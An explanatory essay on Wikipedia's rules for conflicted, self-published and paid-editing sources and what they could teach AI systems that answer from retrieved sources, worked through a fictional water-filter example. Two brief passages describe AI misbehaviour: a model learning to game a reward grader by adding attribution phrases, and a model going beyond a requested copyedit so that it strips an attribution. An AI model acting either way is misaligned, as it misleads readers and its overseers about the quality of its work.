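# What Wikipedia's rules on conflicted sources could teach AI systems that answer from sources

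## What is a conflicted source, and why does it matter when an AI system looks things up?

A conflicted source is one whose author, owner or funder stands to gain or lose from its claims about a given topic, such as a manufacturer's web page about its own product. The volunteers who write the English Wikipedia have spent about two decades working out when to rely on such sources, how to word what they take from them, and what to do when the person editing an article has a stake in its subject. AI systems now face much the same task, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that fetch web pages and compose an answer from them. The library of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in Wikipedia's verifiability policy, warns that most pages in general search engines are self-published or come from businesses with a motive to sell or persuade.

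Take a fictional company, Clearbrook, which makes a household water filter and advertises that it removes 99% of lead. Somebody thinking of buying one asks an AI system how well it works. Eight documents are there to find:

- Clearbrook's product page
- Clearbrook's press release
- three trade sites, each of which repeats the release
- a sponsored article in a well-known magazine
- a university test that Clearbrook paid for
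- a test by a consumer group, which bought the filter itself and measured 82%

Removing 82% of the lead leaves eighteen times as much in the water as removing 99%. Seven of the eight documents trace back to Clearbrook's text or money, so a system that relies on how many pages agree will probably favor the company's figure.

### Interest, bias and error

Wikipedia's verifiability policy lists four senses in which editors use the word "source": the work itself, its creator, the publication and the publisher. Any of them can affect how much to trust a claim. The magazine that carries Clearbrook's sponsored article may have an excellent reputation as a publication, but the work itself is an advertisement. The university test is harder because the funder is the one with an interest, and funders aren't on the list.

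Wikipedia's essay on independent sources defines an independent source as one with no vested interest in the subject it describes. An interest is vested when the author or publisher has a financial or legal relationship to the topic. It can be negative as well as positive, so a rival filter company also has a stake in Clearbrook's figure. The university test does not meet the definition of an independent source. Wikipedia's *Notability cannot be purchased* describes a similar case, in which a man pays two companies to review his book. He wrote neither review, but neither is independent of him because he paid for both.

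Medicine defines conflicts of interest more exactly. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, quote the US Institute of Medicine, which defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For the university's testers, the primary interest is an accurate measurement and the secondary one is keeping a paying client. They have a conflict even if the client did not influence the result. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, which covers editors rather than sources, also defines a conflict by the person's circumstances. A judge married to one of the parties has a conflict even if she rules fairly, and pointing it out describes her situation without questioning her integrity.

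Bias and conflict of interest can each occur without the other. A scholar who passionately favours teaching every child to read, but gains nothing personally from it, is a biased but independent source on literacy. Bero and Grundy offer some rules of thumb for telling the two apart. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, but cannot get rid of their scientific training. A conflict also pushes people towards a predictable conclusion, whereas a scientist who wants fame might find it on either side of a question. Sponsorship can also skew a whole body of research, not just one person's work.

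Wikipedia's essay ties a vested interest to financial or legal relationships, while its guideline lets any outside relationship, including a religious or academic one, create a conflict. The narrower definition is more useful for judging sources. Nearly every author has convictions and training, so a label that covered these could not help anyone choose between Clearbrook and the consumer group. But not everyone thinks money is the main concern. In a 2005 Scottish tobacco case, Lord Nimmo Smith thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the unpaid ones, who had given their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy regard this view as confused and harmful in practice. They cite an analysis of US drug advisory committees in which every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

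A conflicted source can still be right. A company's legally required financial report is not independent of the company, but lying in it can mean prison, and its revenue figure is very likely right. Clearbrook's 99% may be right too, since the consumer group may have bought a faulty cartridge. A conflict changes a claim's value as evidence, and medical researchers have tried to measure by how much.

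Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, is the broadest attempt. It drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the product 1.34 times as often, though this figure is rough because Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. But they did no worse on the usual checks of randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Someone who inspected only the methods of the university's filter test could therefore easily find nothing wrong and still be reading a result that overstates how well the filter works.

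In nutrition the difference can be far larger. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 studies on meat and health. Of the 63 studies with meat-industry funding, 47 (75%) reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 10% of the independently funded ones. This association doesn't show which studies were wrong about meat. Some of the gap may come from the choice of question, since a funder can pay for research on the nutrients in beef but not on cancer. All 63 studies named the funder, but only 33 declared a conflict of interest, so a reader who looked only for declared conflicts would have missed nearly half of the industry-funded studies.

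In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, however, Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between funding and favourable results in 178 hand surgery trials. The main result was favourable in 47% of industry-funded trials and 37% of unfunded ones. But only 32 of the trials had industry funding, so the review could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The safest conclusion from the three reviews is that the tilt exists in many fields, but its size has to be checked in each one, including water filters.

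### How Wikipedia makes its rules

Wikipedia's volunteers write its rules as well as its articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates the site, has legal control and can overrule them, but the community normally governs itself by consensus. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, whoever judges the outcome of a discussion is supposed to weigh the quality of the arguments in light of existing rules, and neither unanimity nor a majority vote is required. Editors usually propose a new rule through a "request for comment", a public discussion that stays open for a week or more, sometimes for a couple of months. An experienced editor who took no part then decides whether the proposal has enough support. Later discussions can reverse the decision.

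The resulting pages differ in authority. Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines describes policies as standards that all users should normally follow, and guidelines as best practices that allow occasional exceptions. Essays contain advice from one or more editors, who can publish them without approval. If a policy and a guideline contradict each other, editors may follow the policy until someone fixes the contradiction.

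This ranking matters for conflicted sources because the relevant rules have different ranks. The verifiability policy lists an "apparent conflict of interest" as one sign of a questionable source. The rules for editors who have a conflict themselves are a guideline, and the detailed account of what makes a source independent is only an essay.

In practice, the distinctions between policies, guidelines and essays blur. According to Wikipedia's essay *The difference between policies, guidelines, and essays*, thousands of editors breach the verifiability policy every week without being blocked, while editors regularly cite certain essays when they argue for a ban. Under a 2025 wording of Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, the actual rules are the "behaviors practiced by most editors", and the written page is a record of them. An AI developer who copies the page therefore still has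 to find some substitute for the editors' habits.

A rule may also have few people behind it. In *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making*, Lodewijk (2026), a Dutch editor since 2005, reports that 150 participants count as a meaningful turnout on the English Wikipedia. He argues that many policies date from the early 2000s and have hardly changed because the discussions are so long and tiring that few people finish them. He writes mostly from experience of the Dutch edition and is unsure how far it applies elsewhere. If he is right about the English edition, some of its rules have survived because editors still find them sound and others because nobody had the stamina to reopen them, and an outsider can't tell which are which from the text alone.

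### How an AI system answers from sources

Grounding means basing an AI system's answer on documents that it receives or retrieves. The common technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search supplies text and a language model writes from it. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, assembled a test set of 458 questions with such a search behind it, and their set-up shows what the early steps involve. For the Clearbrook question the whole sequence runs roughly like this:

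1. The model turns the user's question into a search query. "Clearbrook filter 99% lead" will bring back different pages from "independent test of Clearbrook filter".
2. A search engine retrieves candidate pages. For most of their questions, Cattan and colleagues took Google's top ten results.
3. The system ranks the candidates. Some systems add reranking, in which a second score reorders the documents before the model reads them.
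4. The model reads, though often only in part. Cattan and colleagues cut each page into overlapping stretches of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the stretches that best matched the question.
5. The model writes the answer. It can state 99% as a fact, attribute the figure to Clearbrook in the sentence itself, or set it beside the 82%.
6. The system attaches citations, usually links. A link shows where a figure came from and leaves the reader to discover who paid for it.

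Information lost early in this sequence is hard to recover later. If the consumer group's test ranks eleventh and the system reads only ten pages, the model can't use the test unless it searches again. In the fourth step, a selector that looks for passages about lead may well discard a line such as "This article is sponsored by Clearbrook" because it has little to do with lead removal, even though it is the only sentence that reveals the conflict.

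Researchers have given a good deal of attention to *conflicting* sources, which disagree with each other, and this work is easily mistaken for work on *conflicted* ones. Cattan and colleagues place each question's set of retrieved documents in one of five categories: the documents agree, they complement each other, they express conflicting opinions or research results, some are out of date, or some contain misinformation. The researchers prescribe a way of answering for each category, but none of the categories depends on who gains from a claim.

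Clearbrook doesn't fit well into any of these categories. If the 99% and the 82% count as conflicting research results, the model should summarise both sides neutrally, which treats the seller and the independent tester as equals. If the 99% counts as misinformation, the model should disregard it, but nobody has shown that it is false. The worst case is a search that returns only the press release and the three trade sites. Those four documents all agree, so they would fall under "no conflict", which calls for a direct answer with no hint of uncertainty.

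Filtering out plainly false claims would not help much either. The annotators found misinformation for only five of the 458 questions, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Nobody labelled the pages by who had paid for them.

### Where training could come in

Training shapes how a model treats what it reads before it runs any search, and a developer could introduce a rule about sources at several stages. First, when choosing the training data, the developer could leave out press releases, give them less weight, or label each text with its publisher. In fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, which could credit a company's figures to the company. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader could mark down an answer that presents a seller's claim as established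 fact. But if adding "according to the company" to every sentence earns points, the model could learn that bad habit.

Written behaviour rules set out how a developer wants its model to act. The developer can use them at each of these stages, to draft the examples, to instruct the grader, or to remind the model when it answers. In form, they are the nearest thing an AI system has to a Wikipedia guideline. They differ from one in who writes them, since a company can adopt them without asking anybody outside, and in how fast they change. An instruction sent with each question can change overnight, while a habit from training generally lasts until the developer trains the model again.

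Anyone who wants to borrow Wikipedia's rules needs to find out which of them work on Wikipedia itself, where editors ignore some rules daily and a few hundred people may decide the rest. They also need to find out which rules would still work for an AI system that has to settle the Clearbrook question in seconds, with no editor to object before the buyer reads the answer.

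## How does Wikipedia decide whether a source is independent and reliable?

An editor who wants to cite a document on Wikipedia has three separate questions to answer about it. Wikipedia's essay on independent sources lists them:

- Is the source independent of the subject, or closely affiliated with it?
- Is it self-published, meaning that its author issued it with no separate editor or publisher to check it?
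- Is it primary or secondary? A primary source is where the material originates, such as an autobiography or a laboratory's own measurements. A secondary source builds on material from elsewhere, as a history book does with old newspapers.

The answer to one doesn't settle the others. According to the essay, editors have come across every combination of the three, and any combination can be good for something. Some invented cases from the water filter trade:

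- Clearbrook's founder writes a memoir for a commercial publishing house. It is primary and affiliated with the company, but not self-published.
- Clearbrook's chief chemist reviews other people's research on filters in a peer-reviewed journal. The article is secondary and outside experts have checked it, but the chemist's employer sells filters.
- A retired chemist with no ties to the trade compares published filter tests on her blog. Her comparison is secondary and independent, but self-published.
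- A householder tests his own tap water and posts the reading on a forum, which makes it independent, primary and self-published.

The journal article is the one most likely to fool somebody in a hurry, because "secondary" sounds a lot like "independent".

Most of Wikipedia's rules use "third-party" and "independent" interchangeably, but a third party isn't always independent. A rival filter maker is a third party to Clearbrook's dealings with its customers, but it isn't independent because it has a stake in the result. A local newspaper has no part in the businesses it covers, but it may depend on their advertising for income, which the essay gives as a reason to doubt that it is truly independent of them.

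### The trouble with "self-published"

The question of whether a source is self-published has caused a great deal of argument, although it sounds like the simplest of the three. The answer matters because, under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, self-published material is mostly unacceptable unless it comes from an established expert whose earlier work in the field has appeared in independent publications. Editors may never use it for claims about living people other than the author, even if the author is an expert.

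The policy describes material as self-published if no reviewer without a conflict of interest has validated it. Taken literally, this makes self-publication depend on whether the reviewers are independent. In January 2025 editors opened a discussion, *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025), on whether to rewrite the definition. One editor pointed out that the Berkeley library's warning about web pages, which the policy quotes in support, had not changed since 2000. The editor also complained that the policy listed podcasts as self-published, which would include an award-winning investigative series with its own fact-checkers. Others thought the definition was fine and blamed editors who used the label as a shortcut instead of asking whether a source was reliable.

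Participants in the discussion proposed three competing definitions. The narrowest covers only material that nobody but its author could have blocked, such as personal websites and forum posts, and exempts anything organisations publish. The middle one adds what organisations publish about themselves, including their marketing. The broadest covers everything except what traditional publishers, such as newspapers, publishing houses and peer-reviewed journals, publish about subjects other than themselves.

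Clearbrook's product page is not self-published under the narrowest definition, but the consumer group's test is self-published under the broadest one, unless the group counts as a traditional publisher. A developer who used a "self-published" flag to screen out conflicted sources could therefore admit the seller's page and exclude the only independent test.

Editors had already discussed a case much like the consumer group's. In *Requests for comment/Grey Literature* (2024), they considered whether advocacy groups' grey literature, the reports that organisations issue themselves outside commercial publishing, always counts as self-published. The discussion closed on 31 December 2024 with clear agreement that it does not. Several participants argued that a newspaper's reporters also work for their publisher, so a report can't count as self-published just because its author and publisher belong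 to the same organisation. Another noted that editors already accept the FBI's crime statistics. Many participants cared about whether somebody inside the organisation reviews the work before it comes out.

But outsiders can rarely observe that review. One participant said that editors end up judging the process by the organisation's reputation. Another worried that editors would find the process adequate whenever they liked the conclusions, and had seen an editor dismiss a formal government report as self-published while accepting press releases from advocacy groups.

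### Reliable for what?

None of the three questions settles whether a source is reliable. Under the verifiability policy, the best sources have a professional structure for examining facts, legal issues and arguments, and the more scrutiny they apply, the more reliable they are. An independent source can therefore be very unreliable. The essay on independent sources gives two hypothetical examples: a 1950 book, with no link to the asbestos industry, that declares asbestos insulation completely safe, and a tabloid that reports a film star's abduction by aliens on the word of a guest at the star's mansion.

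Editors judge reliability one claim at a time. A publisher's website is good evidence that a book exists and who wrote it, since the publisher has good reason to get those details right, but it is poor evidence that the book is any good. Clearbrook's product page is a sound source for the size of the cartridge and a weak one for how well it removes lead. Editors who disagree can go to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where they ask about a specific source for a particular statement. Even Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which summarises past discussions of whole publications, opens with a warning that context matters a great deal.

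Wikipedia accepts that many reliable sources are biased, and requires only its articles to be neutral. When a source is biased, editors consider whether it has editorial control, a record of checking facts and some independence from the topic. If it does, they can cite it and mention its bias in the sentence, for example by calling an economist a Marxist.

Editors may not overrule a source on their own authority. If a generally reliable newspaper gets something wrong, an editor who knows better can't add a correction without another reliable source that refutes it. For example, an editor couldn't use her own measurement of the lead in her tap water. In severe cases, a group of editors can agree to remove a false statement, but they don't replace it with their own commentary.

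Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources, and the policy lists warning signs for them. One is a challenged claim supported only by primary, self-published or apparently conflicted sources, as Clearbrook's 99% claim is. Another is a report that somebody spoke against an interest they had previously defended. The report may be garbled or invented, so it needs checking even though people usually find speakers more credible when an admission harms their own interests. If an obscure website announced that Clearbrook had conceded its filter didn't work, editors would want better evidence that the company had said so.

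### Finding hidden dependence

To apply these rules, editors need to know where a document came from, and they often have to find out for themselves. Press releases turn up in the news searches editors use to find reliable sources. Many weaker outlets also print releases with small changes, which Wikipedia's editors and others call churnalism, and these articles deserve no more trust than the releases they copy.

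To spot an article based on a press release, an editor can search for the original release or check for a promotional tone. The essay on independent sources gives the example of a fictional guitar pedal that its maker calls the greatest invention in the history of the electric guitar, while an independent review describes an incremental tweak. But tone is a weak test, because a promotional claim can contain no praise ("The filter removes 99% of lead"), and anyone can ask a language model to remove the praise from a release before publishing it.

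Copying also makes one source look like several. If a syndication company sells one story to fifty newspapers, the essay counts all fifty as a single source. Wikipedia's rules treat news agency reports the same way. Even if the newspapers are independent of the subject, they are not independent of one another. Clearbrook's release and the three trade sites that repeat it therefore count as one source.

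Sponsored articles bypass a publication's editors, though reputable publications label them. If a publication mixes advertising with staff work and doesn't say which is which, Wikipedia editors have reason to doubt all of it. Academic journals have a similar problem with special supplements that industry groups pay for and that the parent journal may not have reviewed. Sometimes the only sign of a supplement is an S added to the page number, but many supplements marked this way are sound.

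Some well-known publications also have contributor sections, where outside writers publish under the publication's name. *Reliable Sources*, a guide from the Wikipedia consultancy Beutler Ink, warns that articles by Forbes contributors don't get the fact-checking that staff articles do. A system that scored sources by publication alone would score both kinds of article the same.

Funding can be harder to detect than that. The essay imagines a non-profit that calls a petrochemical company the planet's leading environmental saviour. The group describes itself on its website as fully independent and community-based, and only further research suggests that corporations paid for it, which US law allows them to do anonymously. Checking the group's wording or web address would not have revealed the corporate funding.

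Wikipedia can also become its own hidden source. The verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia, sites that copy it or publications that rely on it. But a journalist may take a fact from a Wikipedia article without saying so, and an editor may later cite the journalist as proof. Editors call this circular sourcing "citogenesis". In a March 2025 noticeboard discussion, preserved in *Archive 472* (2025), they suspected it in claims about the ancestry of Imran Khan, the Pakistani politician and former cricketer. One editor suggested, as a rule of thumb, suspecting any source that appeared after the fact entered Wikipedia, unless it goes into detail. Wikipedia keeps dated past versions of its articles, so anyone can usually look up when a fact was added. Another comment quoted what Khan had written about his parents' families in a 1988 book. The book predates Wikipedia, so it can't be circular,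 but citing it means relying on Khan's own account of his ancestry.

Wikipedia applies its strictest test of independence when it decides whether a company merits an article at all, which editors call notability. The notability guideline for companies and products requires both the author and the content to be independent. The author must have no relationship with the company, which excludes its employees, investors, suppliers and competitors. The content must include some analysis, investigation or fact-checking by the author, not just the company's account. The trade sites may well meet the first requirement, but they fail the second.

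The essay on independent sources is more lenient. If a newspaper quotes a chief executive on quarterly revenue of $75 billion, the essay counts the article as independent because the newspaper made its own decision to trust the speaker and print the figure. Under the company test, the quotation is still the company's statement about itself. The company test is better for judging how much evidence supports a figure, because a reporter who repeats Clearbrook's 99% has decided the company is worth quoting but hasn't measured anything.

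### Research and its funders

Peer review doesn't make a study independent. The essay describes a scientist who tests a drug with the manufacturer's money and feels tempted or pressured to play down bad results because the funding might stop. It recommends using independent studies where they exist. In fields where conflicts of interest are rampant, it suggests presuming that a publication has a conflict unless shown otherwise, and it cites a finding that nearly 90% of the biggest medical journals don't report their editors' potential conflicts.

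Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, which outranks the essay, relies more on the type of article. Editors should cite reviews that draw together many studies and should generally avoid single experiments. Wiki Education, an organisation that teaches students to edit Wikipedia, tells them in its training material *poor medical sources* to avoid nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews. This applies even to papers by top researchers in top journals.

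The guideline also forbids editors from rejecting a strong type of source, such as a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), in favour of a weaker one because they object to how the stronger one was funded. Without that rule, an editor could reject any review they disliked if they found an industry grant in it. But a review of mostly sponsored trials can reproduce their bias, and the usual checks of method may not reveal it.

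Clearbrook's university test is a single primary study, so on Wikipedia it would be a poor source for the claim that the filter protects children's health, no matter who paid for it. The ordinary sourcing rules would probably apply to the percentage of lead removed, because that is a measurement of a product.

### What a conflicted source can still support

A company usually knows its own founding date and product range better than anyone else does, and a ban on citing it would throw that knowledge away. The verifiability policy therefore lets editors use self-published and questionable sources for information about themselves, on five conditions. Each of them excludes something different from Clearbrook's website:

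1. The material must not be exceptional or unduly self-serving. The size of the cartridge passes. "Removes 99% of lead" does not, since it is the main reason to buy the filter.
2. It must not make claims about third parties. Clearbrook can't be the source for how badly a rival's filter performs.
3. It must not make claims about events with no direct connection to the source. A page on Clearbrook's site about a water scandal in another city is no use.
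4. Nobody should have reasonable doubt that it is authentic. An unverified social media account in Clearbrook's name fails.
5. The article must not rest mainly on such sources. Twenty harmless facts from Clearbrook's website, each acceptable by itself, can still add up to a brochure.

The fifth condition applies to the whole article, so someone checking it sentence by sentence will never notice a breach. The first condition is the vaguest, because companies choose most of what they publish about themselves to make themselves look good. *Avoid self-descriptions*, a Wikipedia essay, interprets that condition strictly, arguing that almost any self-description that editors end up disputing will be self-serving. It adds that even a harmless self-description need not be included, and that it carries no extra weight because it comes from the subject.

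Attribution lets editors use conflicted sources a little more widely. If an organisation is the only source for the claim that 10,000 people came to its protest, editors may write that the organisation said so, but they may not state the figure as fact. The verifiability policy also calls for attribution when sources disagree. Readers can then see whose figure it is and discount it if they wish.

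Attribution only works if readers can see the source's connection to the subject. "A university study found" leaves out the fact that Clearbrook paid for the study, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Attribution also doesn't guarantee a claim a place in the article, since editors can agree that a verifiable claim isn't worth including. It can even mislead when it names the speakers correctly. "Clearbrook claims 99%, while a consumer group claims 82%" doesn't show that the first figure comes from an advertisement and the second from an independent test.

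For the eight Clearbrook documents, the rules lead to roughly these results:

| Source | Independent of Clearbrook? | Usable for | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | No | Routine facts such as cartridge size; at most, what the company advertises | "Clearbrook advertises that its filter removes 99% of lead." |
| Press release | No | The launch date and the company's own position | "Clearbrook said in a press release that …" |
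| Three trade sites | The publishers perhaps, the content no | Nothing beyond the release; all three count with it as one source | Cite the release itself, with the same wording |
| Sponsored magazine article | No | Almost nothing; at most, what the company says in its advertising | "In an advertisement, Clearbrook said …" |
| University test | No, because Clearbrook paid for it | The result, with the funder named; not health claims | "In a test that Clearbrook paid for, university researchers measured …" |
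| Consumer group's test | Yes | The main evidence on lead removal | "A consumer group that bought the filter itself measured 82%." |

Editors would probably argue most about the university test. Some would leave it out, and others would say that readers learn more if the measurement is included and properly labelled. The consumer group's figure also needs attribution because it comes from a single test.

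Wikipedia can also choose not to cover a topic. Under its verifiability policy, a topic without reliable, independent sources shouldn't have an article, and under its guideline for companies and products, there should be several such sources. Clearbrook's filter has only one independent test, so it probably wouldn't get an article. An AI system's user has already asked a question, though, so the system will often have to answer with less evidence than Wikipedia would want for an article.

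### Text written by language models

Even a good source doesn't help if the sentence citing it claims more than the source supports. This is one reason the English Wikipedia now restricts text from language models. On 24 November 2025, editors gave guideline status to a short rule against using these models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). They widened the rule in March 2026, and Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite any article content. One editor described a change of mood from cautious optimism to real worry, according to a 404 Media report cited in Semafor's (2026) *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*.

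The guideline's stated reason is that text from large language models often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies, namely verifiability, neutrality and the ban on original research. Wikipedia's information page on these models also warns about invented material and the burden on volunteers, who have to check new text and often find this slow work. According to the page, volunteers have an informal understanding that anyone who adds text should put in enough effort to spare others from cleaning it up. Models undermine this understanding because they let people produce text with very little effort, while checking it still takes volunteers' time. The guideline gives no error rates and doesn't distinguish between weak and strong models, so better models won't loosen the rule unless editors change it.

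Two exceptions remain. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. They may also use one to suggest refinements to their own writing, if the model adds no content and they review what they accept. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a narrower wording from the same month, which permits only "basic copyedits".

Both wordings come with a warning that a model can go further than the editor asked and change the meaning of the text so that the cited sources no longer support it. This can easily happen with a conflicted source. For example, an editor might ask a model to tighten "Clearbrook says that its filter removes 99% of lead" and get back "The filter removes 99% of lead". The citation still leads to a page with that figure, but the model has removed the attribution that made the sentence acceptable.

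Enforcement is difficult because editors can't tell for certain from a finished paragraph who or what wrote it, and some people write much as language models do. Under the guideline, editors therefore need more than stylistic signs to impose sanctions. They should consider whether the text complies with the core content policies and what else the person has recently edited.

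## What happens when the person editing has the conflict?

Wikipedia's rules on sources work only if the person applying them wants to get the article right. Someone who edits for Clearbrook could cite a reliable source for every sentence and leave out the test that measured 82%. A client may well pay for that, since Wikipedia had more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*).

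Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline covers people who write about themselves, their family, friends, clients or employers. The relationship alone creates the conflict, as it does for the judge married to one of the parties. An accountant at Clearbrook therefore has a conflict when it comes to the article on water filters, but it is only "potential" until he is in a position to decide something about the article. Other editors can call a conflict "apparent" if they have reason to suspect one.

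Editors don't have to establish whether the accountant is being fair. He may not know himself, since, according to the guideline, people with a conflict are sometimes unaware of how much it has influenced them.

### How a paid editor can follow the rules

Suppose Wikipedia's article on household water filters cites the consumer group's 82%, and Clearbrook hires a public relations firm to get the figure changed. An employee of the firm takes on the job. Under the guideline's wording of April 2024, she would proceed like this:

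1. She discloses who is paying her (the firm, which counts as her employer), on whose behalf (Clearbrook, the client) and any other relevant affiliation. She can do so on her user page, on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes, or in an edit summary, the short note attached to each edit. She should also mention it whenever she discusses the topic.
2. She leaves the article alone and posts a request on the talk page, using a template that marks it as coming from someone with a conflict. She describes the change and the reason for it briefly, and points out anything contentious, such as the removal of negative text.
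3. A volunteer with no connection to Clearbrook reviews the request. The volunteer should search for independent sources instead of relying on hers, and should check for missing facts and for harmless detail that might bury something unfavourable.
4. The volunteer either declines the request or makes the edit. In the second case, the edit summary names the paid editor and links to the request.

A careful volunteer would probably refuse to replace 82% with 99%, but would accept a correction to the size of the cartridge. If Clearbrook wanted a new article, the employee should submit a draft to Articles for Creation, where volunteers review drafts before publication. An essay in The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, adds that a paid editor who discloses the conflict and stays out of the article still has to follow the policies on neutrality and promotion, and can't take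 part in an article only to argue for a client.

The review protects readers more than the disclosure does, because few readers will see the disclosure. If a volunteer pastes in large amounts of a company's text, the company has in effect ghostwritten the article, and the only trace is in the edit history and on the talk page. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company's edits to Wikipedia were covert advertising if they aimed to influence customers, and that nobody could expect readers to look for disclosures on user and talk pages. An AI system that retrieves only the article's text will also miss these disclosures.

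Even a frank disclosure can omit a relevant connection. One editor of the article about the businessman Greg Lindberg disclosed that he ran Lindberg's website and that a company called Apex International paid him. The Signpost (2020) added that Lindberg owned Apex, which mostly did security work.

### What the Terms of Use require

In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation amended its Terms of Use to ban paid editing without disclosure on all its sites. The Signpost (2014) predicted that the clause was so broad that the Foundation would have to enforce it selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors. The other parts of the procedure have different standing:

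| Conduct | Standing | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naming employer, client and affiliation when paid | Compulsory | Terms of Use |
| Linking to outside accounts that advertise or obtain paid editing work | Compulsory | Policy for all Wikimedia sites |
| Reviewing an article about one's own client | Forbidden | English Wikipedia's rules on paid editing |
| Editing a client's article directly | Strongly discouraged | Conflict of interest guideline |
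| Sending new articles through review | Advisable | Conflict of interest guideline |
| Disclosing an unpaid conflict, such as a family tie | Advisable | Conflict of interest guideline |

A paid editor who names Clearbrook and then changes the figure herself therefore complies with the Terms of Use but goes against the guideline. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted a stricter "bright line", under which paid advocates would never edit articles directly. The guidance was muddled. DiStaso (2012), in *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement*, pointed out that another Wikipedia page invited public relations staff to fix small errors and update facts such as the number of employees.

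The duty to disclose also depends on what the payment is for. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* gives the example of a professor, who must disclose the payment if her university pays her to write about it on Wikipedia, but not if it pays her to teach and only encourages her to contribute to Wikipedia in general. She still has a conflict when she edits the article about her university, so under the guideline she should disclose it anyway.

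Individual sites can also opt out of requiring disclosure. Under the *Paid contribution disclosure policy* of Wikimedia Commons, the shared media library, people who upload pictures need not disclose payment. Clearbrook's photographer could upload a flattering picture there without saying who paid for it, but would have to disclose the payment to add the picture to an English Wikipedia article.

### Catching those who don't disclose

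Editors can report a suspected conflict on a public noticeboard, but they may not reveal another editor's identity against that person's wishes, because Wikipedia's policy against harassment takes precedence over the guideline. Someone who recognised an account's owner from Clearbrook's staff page couldn't just post the name.

Many undisclosed paid editors run several accounts, known as sockpuppets. This makes one person look like several and limits the damage if editors discover one of them. In a sockpuppet investigation, administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, compare the accounts' technical data and behaviour. Clues include shared devices, or a new account that restores a deleted passage minutes after the account that wrote it was blocked.

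An administrator can block an account from editing, and editors can delete the articles it created. A ban applies to the person, whatever account they use. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, the power to ban belongs to the community, the Arbitration Committee (a panel that editors elect) and the Wikimedia Foundation. An early large case began in 2012, when editors reported suspicious activity linked to about 250 accounts. According to Wikipedia's article on conflict-of-interest editing, the edits were traced to a firm called Wiki-PR, and Wikipedia banned the accounts.

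The Orangemoody case of 2015 was larger still. Price (2015), in *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*, quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement that volunteers had "taken a strong stand against undisclosed paid advocacy" by blocking 381 sockpuppet accounts. They also deleted 210 articles the accounts had created, which were mostly promotional and about businesses, business people and artists. The articles contained biased information, unattributed material and possible copyright violations.

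Orangemoody was also an extortion scheme. The people behind the accounts charged businesses for creating articles and supposedly protecting them, and sometimes threatened to have an article deleted if its subject didn't pay. The disclosure rule was useful because hidden payment already broke the rules, so editors didn't need to prove that each sentence was biased.

### Can software find paid editing?

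Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020) made the first attempt to detect undisclosed paid articles automatically. In *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, they trained a program on features of articles and of the accounts that created them. They took 1,006 known paid accounts from 23 past sockpuppet investigations and identified another 98 by hand. For comparison, they used new articles from March 2019 by people with fewer than 200 edits who, on manual inspection, didn't seem to be working for pay.

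One of the most useful features for detecting paid accounts was the share of an account's edits that changed fewer than ten bytes, or about ten characters. New accounts need about ten edits before they gain certain privileges, so paid editors tend to make ten trivial edits and then publish a promotional article. Paid accounts also edited a narrow set of pages, while other people edited more of the pages in their field.

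The results look excellent. The program reached an AUROC of 0.98 for articles, meaning it would score a random paid article above a random unpaid one 98% of the time. Its average precision, which is the share of flagged articles that really are paid, averaged as the program flags more of them, was 0.91. For detecting paid editors, its AUROC was 0.94 and its average precision was 0.92.

But a program that scores well on a test set could still work poorly on Wikipedia, where paid articles may be much rarer. Suppose a program catches 90% of paid articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the articles it checks are paid, about 95% of its flags are right. If one in fifty is paid, it flags 18 paid articles and 49 unpaid ones out of every 1,000, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

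Something like this seems to have happened. In *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*, a review of the study, Bayer (2020) called the method promising but warned that it might have learned the habits of a few particular agencies. Below the review, an editor who had assembled the data wrote that an earlier version of the model had classified half of all unseen articles as paid. He thought the model might have improved since, though the earlier version's test scores had been similar.

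Other commenters expected professionals to adapt, for instance by making longer edits at the start. One of them, who had also contributed data, guessed that agencies with rich corporate and political clients already knew the volunteers' methods. This editor thought a detector would still be worth having, because cruder operators produce most of the work and filtering them out would free people to pursue the rest. That seems right, as long as someone checks each flag before anyone acts on it.

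### What journalists found in 2026

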